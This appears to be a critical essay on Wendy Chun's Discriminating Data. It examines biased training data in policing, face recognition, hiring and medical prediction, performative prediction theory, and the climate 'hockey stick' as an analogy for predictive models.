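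Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offenses a year, and police record 60 of them in the first district and 20 in the second. A program that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send three quarters of the patrols to the first district, where they will find more offenses to record. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in *To predict and serve?* (2016) by running a commercial policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

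In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford call records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing "dirty data". Examples include arrests based on planted evidence and serious crimes that officers downgraded to improve their statistics. They studied 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for such practices. In nine, they found evidence that dirty data could have reached the predictive system, but they often could not confirm that it had, because police departments rarely disclose what data they use. *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time* adds that generally only departments under review for discrimination or other violations have to produce documentation.

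### Whether better data repairs the fault

Many engineers would reply that the remedy for a biased dataset is a better one, and for faces the evidence supports them. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three *Gender Shades* programs after the companies updated them. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Face++, and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. NIST also blames uneven false positives partly on training data that lacks diversity, and reports that some developers have addressed the gaps since 2019.

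Including many people from a group in the training data may not be enough to prevent a higher rate of false positives for that group. Over three quarters of the people in MS-Celeb-1M are women, according to *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research*, yet false positives remain more common for women. NIST's other explanation is that developers don't train their programs to equalize false positives across groups.

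Balancing the training data also does not correct biased labels. A program will get better at telling Nigerian women apart if it is given more photographs of them with the right names, but more arrest records from the heavily patrolled district will only reproduce the effect of the patrols.

Chun replies to the engineers that some groups are over-recognized as well as under-recognized. The same people whom a camera fails to identify may be on a police list, as in Chicago. Better recognition of Black faces would therefore not end discriminatory policing. For example, two groups might each have 100 shoplifters caught on camera, but because of earlier policing, the database has photographs of 40 of the shoplifters in the first group and 10 in the second. A program that never makes a mistake would identify exactly those 50 people, and the first group would face four times as many arrests for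 the same conduct.

A British case supports both the engineers and Chun. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the program that UK police use to search custody photographs. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that, in a test at a lower accuracy setting, the program's false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

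Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the software dated from 2020 and that its maker had since improved it several times. The Home Office also bought a replacement that it said had "no statistically significant bias", as quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. A technical fix was therefore available, but Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces had successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased. The forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

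### Wrongful arrests

The first six people in the United States to report publicly that police had wrongly accused them after a false face match were all Black. Over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years have been linked to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

In several recent cases, the complaint is as much about the police as about the facial recognition program. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a woman who spent six months in jail and alleges that North Dakota police had no corroborating evidence. According to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), officers in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible matches as grounds for arrest when they should have treated them as leads. *How AI-powered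 bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that one of the people arrested there, a 38-year-old father, lost his freedom and $45,000.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit over a face recognition match. Police had arrested the plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio's complaint says that the department's own policy already treated matches only as leads.

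These cases support Chun's view that the way police use a program matters as much as its accuracy. They are weaker evidence about race, since an officer who doesn't check a match endangers anyone the program picks out. They also show a benefit of accuracy that Chun's reply leaves out, because a correct result would have kept these people out of jail. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Guariglia (2025) goes further in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* and argues that the technology is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate.

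### Where "deep fake" overstates the case

Most training records describe things that happened, unlike a typical deep fake. A photograph in CASIA-WebFace usually shows the actor whose name it carries, and the 60 recorded drug offenses in the first district took place. The mistake is to treat such records as a fair sample. If a reliable survey showed that police detected 6% of offenses in one district and 2% in the other, an analyst could divide 60 by 0.06 and 20 by 0.02 and recover the true figure of 1,000 for each. This correction needs information from outside the police records. No such correction exists for a label like "attractive", because there is no true figure to recover.

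Chun's own evidence also depends on labels treated as correct. Buolamwini and Gebru could find that a program was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women only because they had labeled the gender and skin type of everyone in their photographs. They assembled a better test set because existing ones were unrepresentative, which would have been pointless if an archive could "never" serve as ground truth.

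## What it means to verify a prediction, and what Chun would do with the results

Chun objects to held-out tests in the book's chapter "Correlating Eugenics". If the recorded past is racist and sexist, Chun writes, models "will only be verified as correct if they make sexist and racist predictions". The passage is about programs that infer personality and other traits from people's online activity, like those of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but a hiring example shows the reasoning more simply.

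Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a company, and 250 of each are qualified. Past managers hired all 250 qualified men, only 100 of the qualified women, and nobody else. If developers treat those decisions as the right answers, a model that copies the managers scores 100%. The output of a model that picks every qualified applicant differs from the managers' decisions for 150 women, so that model scores 85%.

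| Model | Men picked | Women picked | Agreement with the managers | Correct about who is qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the managers | 250 | 100 | 100% | 85% |
| Picks qualified men and no women | 250 | 0 | 90% | 75% |
| Picks everyone qualified | 250 | 250 | 85% | 100% |

The middle row matters because a real model probably couldn't copy the managers' decisions exactly. If nothing in the applications distinguishes the 100 qualified women they hired from the 150 they rejected, the best guess about any of these women is that the managers rejected her, since they rejected 60% of them. The most accurate model would then hire no women at all, so pursuing accuracy would make the disparity larger.

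The result depends on the model having sex, or a proxy for it, among its features. Without either, the model could only learn that the managers hired 70% of qualified applicants. It would do best to pick all of them, and no other model with the same features could beat its 85%. "Only" is also too strong, because a held-out test ranks models without setting a pass mark, and a company might well accept 85%.

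### Amazon's hiring tool

Chun's real-world example is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on accounts from five people who knew the project. Starting in 2014, a team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and the tool rated applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

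Amazon noticed the problem by 2015 and made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not rule out bias based on other terms. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs and gave results "almost at random". Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

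In *Reimagining Networks*, an interview with The New Inquiry, Chun says that Amazon's hiring tool learned from all of the company's past hiring decisions and could therefore document past discrimination. Dastin reports only that the models looked for patterns in submitted résumés. If most applicants were men, a model could come to prefer men's wording even if managers had treated every applicant fairly. The tool is therefore good evidence that men dominated the applicant pool, but weaker evidence that managers discriminated. The case also shows that a company can test for more than accuracy, since someone at Amazon checked how the models treated women and counted the result as a fault.

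### When the label is an outcome

Chun's argument is strongest when the label is a past human decision, because a model then gets a perfect score by reproducing every decision. It is weaker when the label records a later outcome. Suppose the company trains its model on whether the people it hired did good work in their first year. If the 250 men and 100 women did equally well, a model that marked women down would lose accuracy. If managers had demanded more of women than of men when hiring, the women they hired might have done better, in which case the model would favor women.

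However, the company knows only how well the people it hired worked. It has no outcomes for the 150 qualified women it turned away, so no test on its records can count their rejection as a mistake. Lenders have the same problem with people they refused. The outcomes can also be prejudiced, for example if the managers who disliked hiring women also write the first-year reviews.

Medical records have a related fault. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) points out that most prediction models are built from data in which some patients had already received the treatment the model is supposed to guide. A low death rate among those patients may show only that the treatment worked.

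### Past cases, future cases and trials

In *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun on Facebook ‘Friendship’ and Predicting the Future* (2022), an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, Chun said that developers test "predictive" models against past data, not future data, so that "truth equals repetition". This is a fair description of a held-out test. Developers can also freeze a model and wait for new cases, which shows whether the patterns it learned still hold. But in the hiring example this would not help the rejected women. If the same managers were still in charge, their new decisions would be as biased as the old ones, and the model that copied them would again score best.

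To find out whether a model leads to better decisions, someone has to compare decisions made with it and without it in a trial. A company could choose some departments at random to use the model in hiring, leave the others as they are, and compare whom they hire and how those people do. To learn about applicants it would normally reject, it would have to hire some of them. That is expensive for an employer, but a lender could make small loans to a few randomly chosen applicants below its cut-off.

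### Predictions that make themselves true

A test on future cases has another weakness, because acting on a prediction can help make it come true. Chun writes that correlations "do not simply predict certain actions; they also form them", as when the lender's higher interest rates led some Northside borrowers to default. David Beer, in *Book Review* (2021), calls this idea an established position in critical data studies, and Chun credits earlier writers such as Oscar Gandy and Cathy O'Neil in her interview with The New Inquiry.

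*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea a mathematical form. Machine learning theory usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, but the paper lets the distribution depend on the model. It writes D(θ) for the population that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. A model is "performatively stable" if it has the lowest error of any model on the population it produces, so that retraining on the new data returns the same model. It is "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error when each model is measured on the population that model would produce.

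They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose 60% of borrowers in one district and 40% in another would miss a payment if everyone paid the same interest. The lender charges more interest where it predicts more missed payments, and each point of predicted risk above or below 50% moves the actual missed-payment rate by a fifth of a point in the same direction. The first model predicts 60% and 40%. When the lender sets interest using those predictions, the missed-payment rates become 62% and 38%. A retrained model predicts those figures, which moves the rates to 62.4% and 37.6%. After a few more rounds they settle at 62.5% and 37.5%. The predictions now match outcomes exactly, and the gap between the districts has grown from 20 points to 25.

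In general, if the original rates are 50% plus or minus μ and the strength of the feedback is ε, the stable model predicts 50% plus or minus μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model predicts 50% plus or minus μ/(1 − 2ε), here 66.7% and 33.3%. The real rates become 63.3% and 36.7%, so the optimal model exaggerates the gap between the districts. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's, because pushing the districts further apart makes borrowers easier to predict. A developer who accounts for the feedback can therefore still increase inequality by minimizing error.

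The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues says when retraining will settle down. It does so, at a single stable model, if

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the population shifts when the parameters change, β limits how abruptly the slope of the penalty for errors can change, and γ measures how sharply that penalty curves around its minimum. Without any one of these conditions, retraining can fail to settle. Suppose everyone does the opposite of what the model predicts. Its predictions will then flip back and forth forever. The theorem also assumes that a given model always produces the same population, whenever someone deploys it. More recently, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extended the guarantee to many more situations, using learning methods that update as data arrive.

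The theory does not show that predictions usually fulfill themselves. Perdomo and colleagues note that a forecast of where crime will happen may bring patrols that deter it, which would make the forecast wrong. Stability also does not show whether borrowers are better off. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) observe in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that the framework leaves out what would happen if nobody deployed a model.

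### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a medical paper by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), examines that comparison. In its main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer but wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumors, which shorten life, also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom treatment helped.

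Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumor. With radiotherapy, 70 of the slow-growing group and 50 of the fast-growing group survive six months. Without it, 70 of the slow-growing group survive, but only 30 of the fast-growing group. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, yet the model appears to improve. Doctors often judge such models by the AUC, the chance that a random survivor had a better predicted outlook than a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients with the worse outlook now do even worse.

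Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC cannot fall in this way if the treatment harms neither group and goes to patients with the better predicted outcome. If the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment helped the group that lost it, using the model has harmed that group. The proof assumes two kinds of patient, a fixed cut-off, an unchanged mix of patients, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals rarely meet all these conditions, so the proof shows that accurate models can do this kind of harm but doesn't show how often they do.

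Calibration is a different check. A model is calibrated if, for example, half of the patients with a predicted survival of 50% do survive. This check would reveal a problem in the example, since only 30% of the fast-growing group survive. But the paper also proves that a model that was calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated in use has changed nobody's outcome, so a model that saves lives will lose its calibration too. If the hospital responds by retraining, the new model will correctly predict 30% survival for the fast-growing group, who will still be denied treatment. The model will be stable in Perdomo's sense, and the 20 deaths will no longer show up as an error.

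Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend trials that give the model to some caregivers at random and compare how patients fare. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests an easier but partial remedy, which is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, although this leaves less data to learn from. According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024), a prediction can also prevent learning when it changes no outcome. If untreated patients would have died even with treatment, doctors can no longer find that out.

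### Treating a prediction as a warning

Acting on a prediction can also make it less accurate. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one, and the model will look worse. Chun wants people to use predictions about society in this way, to prevent what they predict, and her example is climate science. When a trusted climate model predicts a rise of two degrees, she writes, "we seek to fix the world, not the model". A hiring model that rejects women would likewise be a reason to change how the company hires.

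Chun went further on The Good Robot and said that climate models have failed if their predictions come true. It would be more accurate to say that the people who received the warning have failed. Climate projections also estimate the warming to expect from a given path of emissions. If governments cut emissions, scientists can still test the model by running it again with the real emissions and comparing the result with thermometer readings.

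### The hockey stick

Chun's interlude on proxies centers on the "hockey stick", a graph that the climatologists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998 and extended in 1999. It shows temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere over about a thousand years, with a long, nearly flat shaft and a blade that rises steeply in the twentieth century. Thermometer records with wide enough coverage go back only to the mid-nineteenth century, so the three researchers used proxies such as tree rings, ice cores and corals for earlier periods.

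They condensed the larger sets of proxies using principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with a few combined ones. They then worked out how the proxies had varied with thermometer readings between 1902 and 1980, and used that relationship to estimate earlier temperatures. To check the method, they compared its estimates for 1854 to 1901 with thermometer readings they had set aside.

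Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick argued that a step in the analysis favored hockey-stick shapes. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council agreed that the step was flawed but found that it had little effect on the result. The committee had high confidence in the reconstruction for the previous 400 years and less for earlier centuries. Later reconstructions by other methods also found the recent warming unusual.

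This history explains why Chun calls proxies neither innocent nor guilty. There are no thermometer readings from the year 1400, so researchers rely on proxies such as tree rings. But a narrow ring can mean a cold year or a dry one, so tree rings add a new uncertainty even as they reduce the old one. Chun describes proxies as "necessary and inadequate", and asks what people do with them. The effect of a proxy for race also depends on its use. A lender can use an address to penalize Black borrowers, and US regulators have used surnames and addresses to estimate borrowers' race when checking lenders for discrimination.

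The hockey stick had an advantage over the hiring model in that its held-out thermometer readings measured temperature itself, while the managers' decisions only stand in for whether an applicant was qualified.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike the hockey stick, the models that project future warming rest largely on physics, including the conservation of energy and the way carbon dioxide absorbs heat. They can therefore estimate what would happen under emissions that nobody has yet recorded. A risk score built on correlations estimates how often similar people were re-arrested under the policing of the time, but it cannot estimate how often they would be re-arrested with fewer patrols. Using it to guide change would require knowing what causes the re-arrests. Chun accepts part of this point, and cites the sociologists Josh Cowls and Ralph Schroeder on the need to combine correlations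 with causal research.

Courts and companies also apply risk scores to individuals. A judge with a COMPAS score must decide what happens to one defendant that day, and the defendant gains nothing if the score later helps to reform the police. Using COMPAS only for diagnosis would mean keeping it out of such decisions.

The institution also has to want the diagnosis. A company may not, because studying its own hiring model could produce evidence for people who want to sue it. Governments have often been slow to act on climate models too, so the analogy gives little reason to expect that a warning will lead to quick change.

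A model's output may not be enough to prove discrimination, as the Amazon case shows. In the hiring example, the bias is obvious only because we are told who was qualified, and anyone who knew that could see it without a model by comparing the 250 men hired with the 100 women hired. A model is more useful when there are thousands of features to search. Amazon's engineers, for example, could tell where to look from the model's penalty for the word "women's".

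### An audit of police stops

*How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time* mentions that statistical analysis of "stop and frisk", the police practice of stopping and searching people in the street, revealed racial discrimination. One such analysis used a model in nearly the way Chun proposes. For *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff built a model from New York police records of people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The model estimated how likely officers were to find a weapon in each stop, based on what they knew beforehand.

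In more than 40% of the stops, the predicted chance of finding a weapon was below 1%, and Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented in these stops. Part of the reason was that officers stopped people of any race on weaker grounds in high-crime areas. But they also stopped Black and Hispanic people on weaker grounds than white people in similar situations. Because the model predicted whether officers found a weapon, not whether they stopped someone, Goel, Rao and Shroff could judge the decisions to stop people against what the stops found. The records had no outcomes for people whom officers had not stopped.

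### The five-step program and the reviews

Diagnosis is the fourth of five steps that Chun sets out in the book's introduction. The steps are to expose how ignoring differences amplifies discrimination, to question the default assumptions in algorithms and data structures, to find out when and why predictions work, to treat discriminatory predictions as evidence of past discrimination, and to draw on struggles for desegregation to design different algorithms and "modes of verification". In the coda, Chun describes reaching the last step as the book's main goal and asks what it would mean to make civil rights movements the "ground truth" of social network analysis. This is a direction more than a procedure, since a developer would still need to know what to compare a model's output with.

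Beer calls *Discriminating Data* "perhaps the most telling book yet on the topic". He is less sure how its account of power fits with "reverse hegemony", Chun's idea that majorities now form when angry minorities unite against the mainstream. In a review, Bea Wohl describes the book as more a philosophical treatise than a study of technology, and finds some parts too specific and others too simple. She does not recommend it as an introduction, but considers it essential for a theory of resistance to surveillance and social networks.

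In *The Banality of Big Data*, Furiasse (2022) sees the five steps as a useful starting point for scholars but doubts that critique is enough. She asks whether executives would examine the assumptions behind their data more closely if they were morally responsible for the results.
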